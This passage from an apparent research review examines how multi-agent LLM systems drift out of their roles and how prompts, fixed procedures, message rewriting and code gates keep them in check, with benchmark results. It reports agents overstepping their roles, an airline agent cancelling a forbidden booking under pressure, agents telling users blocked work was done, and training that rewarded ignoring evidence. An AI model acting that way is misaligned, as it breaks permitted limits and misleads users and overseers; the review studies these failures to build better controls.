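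However, a clear procedure doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The rewritten text also made the right answer easier to guess, and the share of correct answers from runs that had skipped most of the expected tools rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. Liguori advises keeping such a procedure in the system prompt and adding code checks for the most important rules. At the refund desk, one prompt could then describe the whole process, and the payment tool would still reject any payment without a matching approval.

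## Does fixing the order of turns keep agents in role?

StateFlow and MetaGPT tested whether a fixed order of work gives better results, but not whether it keeps agents in role. Maliha and colleagues tested that most directly, comparing a fixed order with several other methods, including their own Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), which scores and rewrites each message before the other agents see it. Fixing the order removed about a third of the turns in which an agent stepped out of its role.

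### One team under four methods

The team had ten agents: a coordinator, a planner, a retriever, a verifier, a critic, an executor, a monitor, a summariser and two agents that wrote to and read from a shared memory. In the simplest setting, all ten ran on the same model. In the hardest, a policy auditor and a domain specialist joined them, and the twelve agents ran on models from at least five families. Every method used the same role prompts, tools and context limit. A model then used a fixed rubric to judge whether each turn was consistent with the agent's role.

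The main test was EntCollabBench, a simulated company that Yu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026). Its tasks, such as updating a personnel case and then arranging a meeting about it, require several departments to cooperate.

| Method | Ten agents, one model: turns in role | Ten agents, one model: tasks completed | Twelve agents, mixed models: turns in role | Twelve agents, mixed models: tasks completed |
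|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 72.6% | 61.3% | 67.4% | 59.2% |
| Role field on each message | 78.9% | 64.7% | 72.6% | 62.9% |
| Fixed procedure | 82.6% | 68.1% | 78.2% | 66.8% |
| ATC | 91.8% | 74.6% | 93.5% | 76.4% |

The fixed procedure cut the share of out-of-role turns from 27.4% with prompts alone to 17.4% in the ten-agent team, a reduction of 36%, and from 32.6% to 21.8% in the twelve-agent team, a reduction of 33%. Maliha and colleagues also added a ten-agent team that used a mix of models and two other benchmarks, one of general teamwork and one of repairing real software. Across all nine combinations of team and benchmark, the fixed procedure reduced out-of-role turns by 28% to 36%. On EntCollabBench, ATC reduced them by 70% in the ten-agent team with one model and by 80% in the twelve-agent team.

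The fixed procedure also helped when the researchers provoked drift. When they asked an agent in the twelve-agent team to do another agent's job, task success fell by 17 points with prompts alone, by 9 with the fixed procedure and by 6 with ATC. When they sent a correct result through an agent that had no authority to act on it, success fell by 19, 12 and 8 points, respectively.

Maliha and colleagues did not test why a fixed order helps. One plausible reason is that the program calls each agent when its work is due, so the agent sees less of other agents' unfinished work. A Verifier at the refund desk that always receives a complete record doesn't need to look for one. But the order doesn't limit what the Verifier writes during its turn, which would explain why about two thirds of the out-of-role turns remained.

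The researchers built their own version of the fixed procedure for this test. They modelled it on MetaGPT but describe it only as a prescribed order of communication between specialised roles. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about MetaGPT's document formats or about state machines with conditional transitions. The researchers also had less reason to perfect this rival procedure than their own method.

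The role field removed only 16% to 23% of the out-of-role turns. Shekkizhar and colleagues had more success with a similar idea in negotiations between two agents. Each agent filled in a form with its own role first and its message second, and the program passed only the message to the other agent. Agents then took on their partner's role in 9% of conversations. That figure excludes the Gemini models, which had trouble combining such forms with tools, and one of which had the highest rate of all without the form. Repeating each agent's identity every few turns worked less well because it disrupted the conversation. Writing "customer" in the form immediately before the message may remind the agent of its role, whereas a label that a program attaches afterwards cannot influence the message. Maliha and colleagues don't specify which kind they used.

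### How ATC scores and corrects a message

ATC needs a role contract for each agent, which lists the behaviours that the role requires and those it forbids. It also needs a description of the role and some messages that fit it. An encoder, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, converts these into a set of directions that represent the role. For each new message, the system goes through nine steps:

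1. The encoder turns the message and its context into a vector *z*.
2. The program finds *Pz*, the part of *z* that lies along the agent's own role directions. The out-of-role term is the squared length of the rest, *O* = ‖*z* − *Pz*‖².
3. It finds *Qz*, the part of *z* that lies along the directions of all the other roles. The leakage term is *L* = ‖*Qz*‖².
4. A classifier estimates how strongly the message asserts, retrieves, executes, delegates and so on. The speech-act term *S* is the total for the acts that this role may not perform.
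5. The contract term *C* is the number of forbidden behaviours in the message plus the number of required behaviours missing from it.
6. The program adds these up as the "role-drift energy", *E* = *O* + *L* + 0.5*S* + 0.75*C*.
7. It calculates a target, the vector *z*′ within the agent's own role directions that minimises ‖*z*′ − *z*‖² + 0.5‖*Qz*′‖². The first part keeps the target close to the original message, and the second moves it away from other roles.
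8. A model rewrites the message to fit the target and the contract.
9. The program scores the new version and releases it.

In a pilot sample, turns that stayed in role averaged 0.18 for *O*, 0.11 for *L*, 0.07 for *S* and 0.05 for *C*, which gives an energy of 0.36. Drifted turns averaged 0.57 for *O*, 0.49 for *L*, 0.36 for *S* and 0.31 for *C*, which gives an energy of 1.47.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent that writes to the shared memory recommended option B because it was cheaper. The rewritten message recorded only that option B had the lowest cost, so that others could make the choice, as intended.

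The penalty on leakage is mild because some overlap between roles is legitimate. For example, a planner and a verifier both have to reason about evidence. When Maliha and colleagues banned all overlap with other roles' directions, task success in the twelve-agent team fell from 76.4% to 69.8%. They also examined 100 turns with legitimate overlap and found that rewriting did harm in 5.6% of cases, rising to 18.4% when the penalty was four times as strong.

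Steps 8 and 9 achieve less than they may seem to. The target in step 8 is a list of numbers, and it is unclear how that can guide a model that accepts only text. For such models, Maliha and colleagues describe the step as a revision within the role's constraints. In step 9, their published algorithm records the new score but releases the message regardless, so ATC in this form requires a rewrite but cannot refuse a message. A refund desk could make better use of the new score by sending the message to a human employee if it still fails.

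### How reliable is the comparison?

The average drift energy in the twelve-agent team fell from 0.41 with prompts alone to 0.11 with ATC. ATC rewrites messages specifically to lower that number, so the drop is not independent evidence. The share of turns in role is better evidence, but a model judged it, and Maliha and colleagues don't report how often that model agreed with people. The model that Shekkizhar and colleagues used as a judge agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations.

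A judge that reads messages may also approve them too easily because of their wording. Suppose the Verifier's draft tells the Retriever to pull the courier's records, and the rewritten version says that the Verifier cannot confirm the second parcel without them. The new message sounds like a Verifier, but the Retriever may respond to it exactly as it would have responded to the draft.

Task success, which is harder to improve through wording alone, rose from 59.2% to 76.4% in the twelve-agent team. However, ATC also gives every message a second draft, which might improve the work even without any reference to roles. The experiment lacked the comparison needed to check this, a method that rewrote every message without a role target. The closest was a version of ATC without the role directions but with the speech-act and contract checks. It completed 68.2% of tasks and kept 80.1% of turns in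 role.

Some other figures are hard to explain. A version that scored messages but did not rewrite them kept 82.9% of turns in role, compared with 67.4% for prompts alone, although scoring a message shouldn't change it. Rewriting every message should roughly double the number of model calls, but the reported average rose only from 12.4 to 15.2 per run. With a limit of 512 output tokens per turn, 12.4 calls could produce at most about 6,300 tokens, but the paper reports 116,000 generated tokens per run. Perhaps that figure includes the input.

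If the number of calls is right, the twelve agents took about one turn each. The experiment would then be weak evidence about long conversations, and the observed drift could hardly come from role prompts slowly losing their influence. The models are named only in the released code, so readers can't tell from the paper alone how current they are.

A version of ATC that uses less computation rewrites only the messages whose energy exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it rewrote 24.7% of messages and kept 85.1% of turns in role, still more than the fixed procedure's 78.2%. None of the reported tests combined ATC with a fixed procedure, although a designer could use both.

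### Checks that use only code

ATC relies on models to encode, classify and rewrite messages. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a commercial system that checks handovers without a language model, by comparing each one with a contract that lists permitted amounts, identities and other limits. In one simulated insurance claim, the system stopped a payout of €1,310 because the contract allowed only €810.

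Maat includes a check on role boundaries, but Elina acknowledges that there is little evidence about it. The main experiment planted errors in the data of six simulated workflows, over 522 runs, so it is more relevant to the consequences of role drift than to drift itself. A check on amounts would stop an Executor from paying more than was approved, whether it had left its role or misread the verdict. The same check would miss a Verifier that starts planning, because its advice breaks no rule about amounts.

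The results also show that getting the rules right takes a lot of work. Elina reviewed all 94 times Maat stopped a workflow and found that 35 were false alarms. Most came from a single fault that carried over a record of failures from earlier runs, so correct work faced the strictest checks. In eight others, Maat treated a legitimate empty answer, such as a patient having no allergies, as missing data.

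The first version of the paper counted these false alarms as successes and claimed an improvement in all six workflows. In the correction, Elina, who works for the company behind Maat, withdrew that claim. If false alarms count as failures, four of the six workflows did worse with Maat than without it.

### Role drift inside a fixed order

Agents in ChatDev, a simulated software company, can overstep their roles even though code fixes the order of its phases. In *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used two small open models to study the phase in which the chief executive and chief product officer agree on what to build. An agent overstepped its role at least once within ten turns in 46.4% of test cases with Qwen2.5-7B and 43.4% with Llama-3.1-8B.

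Zhou and colleagues then trained both agents further on conversations in which neither had overstepped. The rates fell to 8.4% and 0.2%, so this training removed most of the drift that remained under the fixed order.

The software improved much less than the agents' adherence to their roles. On a second set of tasks, Qwen's overstepping rate fell from 81.3% to 15.5%, but its overall quality score rose only from 0.677 to 0.691. Llama's rate fell from 62.3% to zero, and its score rose from 0.617 to 0.676. These small gains contrast with the large gains in task success that Maliha and colleagues report, and they suggest that much of the overstepping in ChatDev did little damage.

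Cemri and colleagues describe a case that did cause trouble, in which ChatDev's chief product officer sometimes ended the discussion without the chief executive's consent, before the two had dealt with all the constraints. They tried two remedies on 32 programming tasks. They first rewrote the role prompts to explain who reports to whom, give the chief executive the authority to end conversations and tell the tester to look for edge cases. They also changed the order of work so that the program repeated earlier steps until the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds.

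They made similar changes to a pair of AG2 agents that solve school maths problems. In the new prompt, they told the agents to verify their answer. The new order of work replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

| Version | ChatDev, 32 tasks | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
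| Rewritten prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New order of work | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

In their introduction, Cemri and colleagues attribute a gain of 9.4 points to a workflow change that gave the chief executive agent the final say. Their appendix shows that the gain came from rewritten prompts, so it is evidence for clearer role prompts and not for enforcement in code. The gain is also only three tasks, from eight of 32 (25.0%) to eleven (34.4%).

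With the new order of work, the agents solved 13 of the 32 tasks. But the new order also added rounds of review, which could improve a program even if the agents kept to their roles no better than before. In AG2, the new order did no better than the new prompt. With GPT-4, its improvement over the original was not statistically significant.

Another part of the same study provides evidence about MetaGPT's written handovers. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same 100 programming tasks. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model judge found an agent disobeying its role in four of ChatDev's runs and one of MetaGPT's. With the weaker CodeLlama-7B, it found this in 45 of ChatDev's runs and 12 of MetaGPT's.

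Both systems fix the order of the phases, so the difference may well come from exchanging documents instead of talking. But the systems also differ in other ways, and the choice of model had a larger effect than the choice of system. MetaGPT also had more trouble with verification. With the Qwen model, 51 of its runs had missing or incomplete checks, compared with 16 of ChatDev's.

### Why estimates of role drift differ

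Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. The most common type, needlessly repeating a step, made up 15.7% of the failures, while disobeying a role made up only 1.5%. That low share seems at first to conflict with Maliha and colleagues' finding that about three turns in ten were out of role when agents had only prompts.

Part of the explanation is that drift can be common and still make up a small share of failures when a weak team also fails in many other ways. In the ChatDev runs with CodeLlama, an agent disobeyed its role in 45 of 100 runs, but the judge recorded 801 failures in total, so role disobedience made up only 5.6% of them.

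Rates per turn and per conversation also differ greatly. If every turn carried the same independent risk, Zhou and colleagues' rate of 46.4% of cases within ten turns would mean about 6% of turns. On the same assumption, Maliha and colleagues' rate of 27.4% of turns would mean some drift in 96% of ten-turn conversations. The risk is unlikely to be independent between turns, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two teams counted different things.

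Their definitions differ. Maliha and colleagues count a verifier's planning as drift even if it does no harm. Cemri and colleagues were looking for failures, so they would be less likely to count harmless planning. They also put related faults, such as ending a task too early, in separate categories, which could cover some of what the chief product officer did. Zhou and colleagues' figures depend on which markers they count when agents announce a decision. Their rate for Qwen was 46.4% when they counted only correctly formatted markers and 67.0% when they also accepted badly formatted ones.

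Zhou and colleagues' other measure, a "role clarity" score, can fail to reflect a large change in behaviour. It compares each agent's messages with every role description and turns the similarities into shares that add up to one. If *A* is the table of these shares and *I* is the table in which each agent matches only its own role, the score is 1/(1 + ‖*A* − *I*‖), where ‖*A* − *I*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For two agents whose messages match both roles equally, every share is 0.5, ‖*A* − *I*‖ is 1 and the score is 0.5.

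Before the extra training, the models scored 0.53 and 0.50, so the measure barely separated the two roles. Ordinary training on in-role conversations cut Qwen's overstepping from 46.4% to 10.6%, but its score fell slightly to 0.52. The score reached 0.91 only when Zhou and colleagues made it part of the training objective, and that lowered the overstepping rate by only 2.2 more points. This is a reason for caution about ATC's drift energy too, because its two most heavily weighted terms are also based on text similarity computed by an encoder.

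Judges that read whole conversations also make errors. Cemri and colleagues' judge agreed with human experts on 94% of labels but found only 77% of the failures the experts marked. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) uses direct probes instead of a judge, such as checking whether an agent that should only split a question into parts has put the answer in those parts.

Even an accurate measure of overstepping would miss many team failures. Yu and colleagues' original tests on EntCollabBench used the benchmark's own eleven roles. Each agent had only the tools for its job, and the servers rejected calls without a valid identity. Strong models often carried out more than 80% of the individual agents' parts correctly, but the best model completed only 62% of the tasks. A central cause was poor delegation. Agents failed to pass work on, passed it on too early or left out information that the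 next agent needed. At the refund desk, for example, a Verifier could stay in role but approve a refund without giving the amount, which would leave the Executor unable to pay it.

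## Is it enough to show the model its state, or must code enforce it?

A program that tracks the state of a task can show the agent which steps are finished, tell it what to do next, or block any action that is out of order. Researchers usually test such a system as a whole, so the result doesn't show which of these made the difference. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) kept the tasks and models the same and changed only how the state reached the agent.

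These studies tested single agents that had to carry out steps in the right order. No agent worked alongside another whose work it could take over, so the results bear on role drift only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because a designer who wants an agent to keep to its role must also choose between reminding it of that role and preventing it from leaving it.

### Four levels of control

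In each run, a user gives the agent a plan for a purchasing project, with steps such as asking suppliers for quotes and placing the main order. Over 44 turns, the user asks for the steps out of order and changes the plan halfway through. The user also sets traps. Two requests come too early, two concern steps the agent has already finished, and one asks about a step the user has cancelled. Once, the user explicitly orders the agent to redo a finished step.

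Zhang and colleagues describe the state of such a project as a task-state machine, *G* = (*V*, *E*, *σ*, *α*):

- *V* is the set of steps.
- *E* is the set of prerequisites. If (*u*, *v*) is in *E*, step *v* requires step *u*.
- *σ* gives each step a status. A step is cancelled if the user has cancelled it, done if there is proof that the agent carried it out, blocked if a prerequisite is unfinished, and otherwise still to do.
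- *α* is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered again.

An agent proves it has finished a step by including a receipt in its reply, a line that contains the step's completion code and the number of the current request. Claiming to have finished without a receipt doesn't change the step's status.

The four levels use this state more and more forcefully:

1. With the transcript alone, the agent sees the plan and the conversation so far.
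2. With a checklist, the program adds an accurate list of every step's status to each user message.
3. With a directive, a separate model call, the "matcher", works out which step the user means. The program then adds one instruction, for example that the step is already done and the agent should not repeat it.
4. With an enforcement gate, the agent gets the same directive, and the program also refuses to book a step that is cancelled, blocked or already done. This is an admission check on actions.

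In one run, the agent obtained an insurance certificate for a delivery at turn 15. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance, with a new request number but no complaint about the existing certificate. The agent should have answered that this was already done. With the transcript alone, it booked the step again. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was already marked as done, but booked it again. With the directive, it replied that no further action was necessary. At the fourth level, it also booked nothing new, so the gate had nothing to block.

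A run counted as a success only if the agent carried out every permitted request exactly once and did nothing else. These are the success rates on ten-step projects, with 128 runs in each cell:

| Level | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directive | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

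Without reasoning, an accurate checklist helped much less than a direct instruction. With reasoning, none of the differences between neighbouring levels was statistically significant.

The gate's scores are high partly by design. A program with no memory that carried out every request would have succeeded in 99% to 100% of runs behind the gate, so the gate's score reflects the accuracy of the recorded state more than the agent's behaviour. The scoring also penalised some harmless replies by treating a refusal that quoted the code and request number as a booked step. When Zhang and colleagues counted these replies as refusals, the larger model's rates without reasoning became 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%, and the gap between the directive and the gate was no longer significant.

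### Why an accurate checklist is not enough

To find out what went wrong, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 moments at which the larger model, without reasoning, had been asked to do a step that was already finished. They replayed each one several times, changing one thing at a time. With the original transcript, the model repeated the step in 21% of its replies. In most of the repeats they examined, it never mentioned that the step was done. It checked the prerequisites, found them complete and went ahead without checking whether it still had to do the step.

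The checklist halved the rate to 10%, and the directive cut it to 1%. The model seems to have relied mainly on its own earlier booking. When the researchers deleted the reply containing that booking from the history, the rate rose to 79%.

When Zhang and colleagues told the agent to keep its own status list, success on the ten-step projects rose to 70%, compared with 55% for the program's checklist, even though nobody verified the agent's list. But the agent didn't always act on its list. In 24 of the 26 cases where it repeated a step, the list already marked that step as done.

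Success also depended on where the directive was placed, falling from 84% to 39% when it moved from the user's message to the system prompt. Role prompts are normally in the system prompt, which is a reason to repeat the most important limits next to each new message. The success of Shekkizhar and colleagues' form, in which agents wrote down their role just before each message, is consistent with this.

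A directive works only if the model obeys it. With reasoning off, on 15-step projects, Qwen3.6-35B obeyed 85% of the directives that told it not to act, Qwen3-235B obeyed 95%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest of the three, obeyed all 180. Even at 95%, many runs can fail, because each run contains five or six of these directives and a single mistake fails the run.

### When the gate is wrong

Zhang and colleagues had the agent's own model build the state machine from the user's plan, so the gate enforced the model's mistakes. Across 1,280 runs with the larger model, the agent failed to carry out a permitted step 68 times. In 35 of these, the state machine wrongly marked the step as blocked, for instance because a cancelled step was still listed as a prerequisite. A simple check for missing codes, leftover cancelled steps and circular prerequisites would have flagged every run in which this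 happened.

The researchers damaged the state on purpose to see how much such errors matter. Success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per run, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5. In runs with a single error, wrongly marking a step as done made the run fail all twelve times, while deleting a prerequisite never did. The agent usually followed the false directive and left the step undone. At the refund desk, a customer whose refund was falsely marked "paid" would never get her money.

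Rebuilding the list of finished steps from the stored receipts would have corrected 409 of the 417 decisions that the damage had changed. The desk could similarly check the bank's payment records before relying on its own status field.

The matcher is another weak point. Zhang and colleagues had a different model reword the user's requests, so that "place the main equipment order" became "the major equipment acquisition". The matcher still identified the right step almost 98% of the time, but it sometimes confused this request with a similar one. On 64 runs with 15 steps, the gate's success rate fell from 100% to 78% and the directive's from 92% to 58%. The transcript and checklist versions did no worse than before, because the agent itself understood the new wording.

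With about 19 such requests in each run, even a small error rate spoils many runs. A refund desk could avoid some of these errors by asking for an order number instead of using a model to infer which order the customer means.

### Why a gate cannot force an action

A gate can stop the Executor from paying before approval, but it can't make the Executor pay afterwards. Zhang and colleagues relate this to a 2000 result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider. He showed that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce exactly those rules whose violations each happen at a definite moment and can't be undone later. "Never pay before approval" is such a rule, because the first unapproved payment breaks it permanently.

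"Always send a confirmation after a refund" is different because code can't detect a violation while the conversation continues, since the agent may still send the confirmation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* writes such rules as G(*refund* → F *confirm*), where G means "always" and F means "at some later point". The code can only remind the agent to send the confirmation and record a failure if the conversation ends first.

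A designer can replace F with X, which means "as the next action". The code can then reject any other action after a refund until the agent sends the confirmation, but the agent can still stop without sending it.

Code that takes actions itself can do more than code that only blocks the model's actions. StateFlow's program lists the database tables instead of waiting for the model to do it, and a refund desk's program could send confirmations automatically. This works for fixed actions that need no judgement, but a program that calls the Verifier can't ensure that the verdict is right.

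For the same reason, a gate doesn't completely remove the need for the model to follow instructions. When Zhang and colleagues moved the directives to the system prompt, where the models often ignored them, the larger model's success rate with the gate fell from 98% to 66%. The smaller model's rate on 15-step projects fell from 97% to 26%. The gate still refused forbidden bookings, but the agents left too much of the permitted work undone.

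Refusals can also mislead the user. On 15-step projects, the smaller model had 86 bookings refused, and in 70 of these cases its reply to the user read as if it had done the work. The agent learned of the refusal only on the next turn, after it had replied. A customer might be told that her refund was on its way when the gate had just blocked it. When the program reported the refusal immediately and let the agent rewrite its reply, the misleading replies disappeared and the success rate stayed about the same.

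### An airline and a simulated week

Zhang and colleagues also tried the gate on two benchmarks from other researchers. In the airline part of τ²-bench, an agent handles requests to change or cancel flights under a written policy. The booking tools don't check the cancellation rules, so an agent that gives in to a customer can cancel a flight it shouldn't. Qwen3-235B compiled the policy into 16 rules, and code checked each change against them. Every version had the full policy in its system prompt and ran each of 50 tasks twice.

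| Version | Tasks passed | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant state shown | 52% | 4 |
| Warning, but a repeated request goes through | 49% | 8 |
| Enforcement gate | 54% | 0 |

The last three versions differ too little in tasks passed to rank them, but only the gate prevented every forbidden change. In one run with the warning, the simulated customer said that an airline employee had already promised the cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the booking didn't qualify, but cancelled it as a "goodwill gesture". A warning is therefore a poor safeguard against persistent customers, who are also the most likely to ask for unjustified refunds.

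The compiled rules would have blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. But when the researchers compiled the policy again with an earlier version of the rule vocabulary, the resulting rules would have blocked ten of them, mostly because the model had interpreted the policy more strictly. A company that compiles its refund policy this way has to test the rules on refunds it knows are valid.

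PM-Bench produced the opposite result. The benchmark takes an agent through a simulated week in which the agent has to carry out 81 intentions at the right time. The cue may be an event in the story, a clock time or information the agent has to look up. Finished tasks disappear from the menu, so the agent can't repeat them, and the hard part is noticing that something is due.

Here, the gate blocked any action that the matcher did not consider due. Scores run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed and mistaken actions. Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 with the transcript, 0.77 with a record of its intentions and 0.70 with the gate. For Qwen3.6-35B, the gate lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.55. It blocked about 21 actions per run, of which about 17 were correct. A gate that blocked only finished or cancelled intentions scored higher, at 0.72 for Qwen3-235B and 0.66 for Qwen3.6-35B, but still lower than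 showing the record. All these runs repeated the same scripted week, so they are weaker evidence than the airline results.

The difference is that code can use facts in a database to determine whether a ticket qualifies for cancellation, but it has to rely on a model's judgement of whether a passage in a story means that it is time to act. When that judgement is wrong, the code enforces the mistake.

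### Showing one step at a time without blocking

Yu and colleagues, in *Compile, Then Page*, chose to guide the model rather than block it. They argue that hard blocks are brittle because users change their minds and evidence can arrive in several valid orders. Their system tracks the procedure and shows the model the part it needs, but lets it do something else.

A compiler first turns a procedure's formal rules into a program, without using a language model. Each customer goal has a main function, and each condition has a smaller function that explains how to check it. For a credit card application, the steps are roughly these:

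1. The main function tells the model to collect the customer's details.
2. The model calls the function that checks whether the username exists.
3. The system replaces the main function in the model's context with the checking function, which names the tools to use.
4. The model runs a tool and returns a verdict, with an excerpt from the tool's output as evidence.
5. The system brings back the main function at the next step, with the verdict filled in.
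6. If the check failed, the model refuses the application. Otherwise it continues, and applies for the card once all the checks have passed.

The part on display, called the active frame, averages about 570 characters, compared with about 10,000 for the full official text. The model can still apply for the card without checking anything. The system won't stop it, but the log will contain the action without the required evidence.

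Yu and colleagues tested this on the Bank tasks of SOPBench, a benchmark for following procedures. Of the 125 tasks, 39 required the agent to do what the customer asked and 86 required it to refuse. They compared the official text, the full compiled program as text, and the same program shown one frame at a time.

| Model | Official text | Compiled text | One frame at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
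| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

Most of DeepSeek's improvement came from the compiled text, which is still only a prompt. Its correct refusals rose from 68.6% with the official text to 93.0% with the compiled text and 100% with single frames, while its success on the other tasks hardly changed. The last step of 6.4 points rests on few tasks, with single frames helping in nine and hurting in one. The evidence is stronger across all seven SOPBench domains, where single frames gained 58 tasks and lost 19 for DeepSeek, and gained 75 and lost 31 for Qwen3.7-Plus.

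This seems to conflict with Dennis and colleagues' argument that a model works better when it can see the whole procedure. Yu and colleagues tested a compromise that put the active frame first and the full program below it. Across the seven domains, DeepSeek passed 88.2% of tasks with the compiled text, 91.0% with the compromise and 92.9% with the active frame alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from pointing out the current step, and hiding the rest did no harm. Each frame also contained everything the model needed for its current check, while the node instructions in the LangGraph comparison may not have.

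The two weakest models did much worse with single frames. GPT-4o-mini often kept running checks after it had completed the customer's request. In 19 of its 64 failures, the outcome was correct and only the sequence of calls was wrong. Counting these as successes would still leave it 11 points below its score with the compiled text.

When Yu and colleagues asked four models, including these two, where they were in the procedure, all four answered almost perfectly. The weak models could identify their place but did not reliably act on it. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen3.6-35B, which often wrote that a step was done and then booked it again, but this fault almost vanished when the model had to call a real tool instead of writing a line of text.

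Single frames also use more tokens. DeepSeek read an average of about 169,000 per Bank task, compared with 86,000 for the compiled text, because the system needed more model calls. Zhang and colleagues' gate, by contrast, used no more tokens than the transcript alone because the agent's replies became shorter.

### Which models benefit?

A gate can stop a wrong action whether or not the model follows instructions, so it can help weak models most. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, a gate raised the success rate by 73 points for Qwen3.6-35B, by 60 for Qwen3-235B and by only 15 for Qwen3-235B with reasoning. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* reports the same pattern on SOPBench. When the weaker Flash-Lite replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the safety score fell from 94% to 45% with rules in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with rules in code.

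Guidance works only if the model follows it, which explains why Yu and colleagues' frames helped strong models and harmed weak ones. But the directives Zhang and colleagues tested were also guidance, and they raised the smaller model's success rate by 43 points. One likely reason is that a directive gives the model a conclusion, such as "this step is done", while a frame gives it a procedure for reaching one.

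The term "weak model" also means something different in each paper. Qwen3.6-35B was the weakest model in Zhang and colleagues' study, but it was in the middle of Yu and colleagues' range, where single frames made no clear difference. The models that did worse with single frames, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, date from 2024, and few designers would choose them for a new refund desk.

At the other end of the range, a model may need only a clear rule. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning enabled, only the transcript. It succeeded in 16 of 32 runs when the plan did not say that each step should happen only once, and in all 32 when the plan included a sentence saying so. Even with no failures in 32 runs, the true failure rate could be nearly one in ten, which would be far too high for payments.

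A model's general ability is only a rough guide to whether it needs a gate. On the airline tasks, the larger Qwen model attempted a forbidden change in 24% of runs, and the smaller, newer one in 3.5%. The gate therefore made no clear difference to the smaller model, which passed 73.0% of the tasks without it and 75.5% with it. Most of its mistakes were wrong details in permitted changes, such as the wrong flight, and the rules couldn't detect those.

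In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested seven models on procedures built from simple arithmetic tools and scored each run from 0 to 1 for compliance with the procedure. In one version, code blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it. Compliance rose for five models and fell slightly for the other two, which had complied best without any intervention. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the two strong models in Yu and colleagues' study, improved the most, from 0.60 to 0.87. So a model that follows guidance well can still break many rules without it. A designer should measure how often the chosen model breaks the rules in question, because its general reputation is a poor guide to this.

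How the code responds to a violation matters too. In another version, Elkoussy and Perez ended the run after repeated violations, and three of the seven models complied less well than with no enforcement because they had no chance to recover. They also warn that stopping halfway can leave a system in an inconsistent state, for example when the desk has paid a refund but not recorded it.

### From steps to roles

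One of Zhang and colleagues' tests came close to role drift. They rebuilt their task in LangGraph with real tools and asked for steps whose prerequisites were unfinished. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes carried out the prerequisites unasked and then did the requested step. The gate allowed this because the actions were in the right order. Success with this gate was 88%, the same as with directives alone. A stricter gate that allowed only the step the user had requested eliminated these errors. Success rose to 96%, though with 50 runs per version the improvement was not statistically significant.

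At the refund desk, an Executor told to pay an unapproved refund could likewise record an approval itself and then pay. A gate that checked only whether an approval existed would let the payment through, so the gate must also check that the approval came from the Verifier. Code can check this as easily as it can check whether a step is done, provided that the program, not the agent, records who sent each message.

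Deciding whether a sentence in the Verifier's reasons amounts to planning is harder because it requires judging free text, as in PM-Bench. ATC's scores depend on the same kind of judgement, so a gate that blocked every message with a bad score could hold up legitimate work whenever the scoring model was wrong. For such messages, a designer might do better to put a reminder of the Verifier's role next to each new case and keep the hard gate for payments.

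## Do rules in code hold when leaving the role pays?

Most of the agents described so far had nothing to gain by leaving their roles. They left them because they lost track of whose job was whose or tried too hard to help. Two experiments from 2026 tested agents that could gain from leaving their roles. In one, agents could get a better training score by doing another agent's work, and they did so even though code fixed the order of turns. In the other, agents could earn more by breaking a rule, until code began to fine them for it.

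### How training can empty a role

In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker trained two small teams with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They scored only the final answer.

The first team answers yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia. One model writes a search query, a fixed search program fetches passages, and a model called the Reader answers. The Reader's role prompt instructs it to use the passages and to say so if they don't support an answer. When the search program fetches the wrong passage, as it sometimes does, the Reader gets no reward for keeping to its role but sometimes gets one for answering correctly from memory, so training reinforces answering from memory.

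Accuracy can't reveal this change, so the researchers altered the passages. For the question of whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, they replaced the true passage about Mount Diablo with one that puts it in Nevada. A Reader that uses the passages should now answer no. The Reader followed the altered passage in 86% of such cases at first but in only 54% after training, close to the 50.6% expected of a Reader that ignores the passages. Elsewhere the paper gives the final figure as 59% or 75%, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

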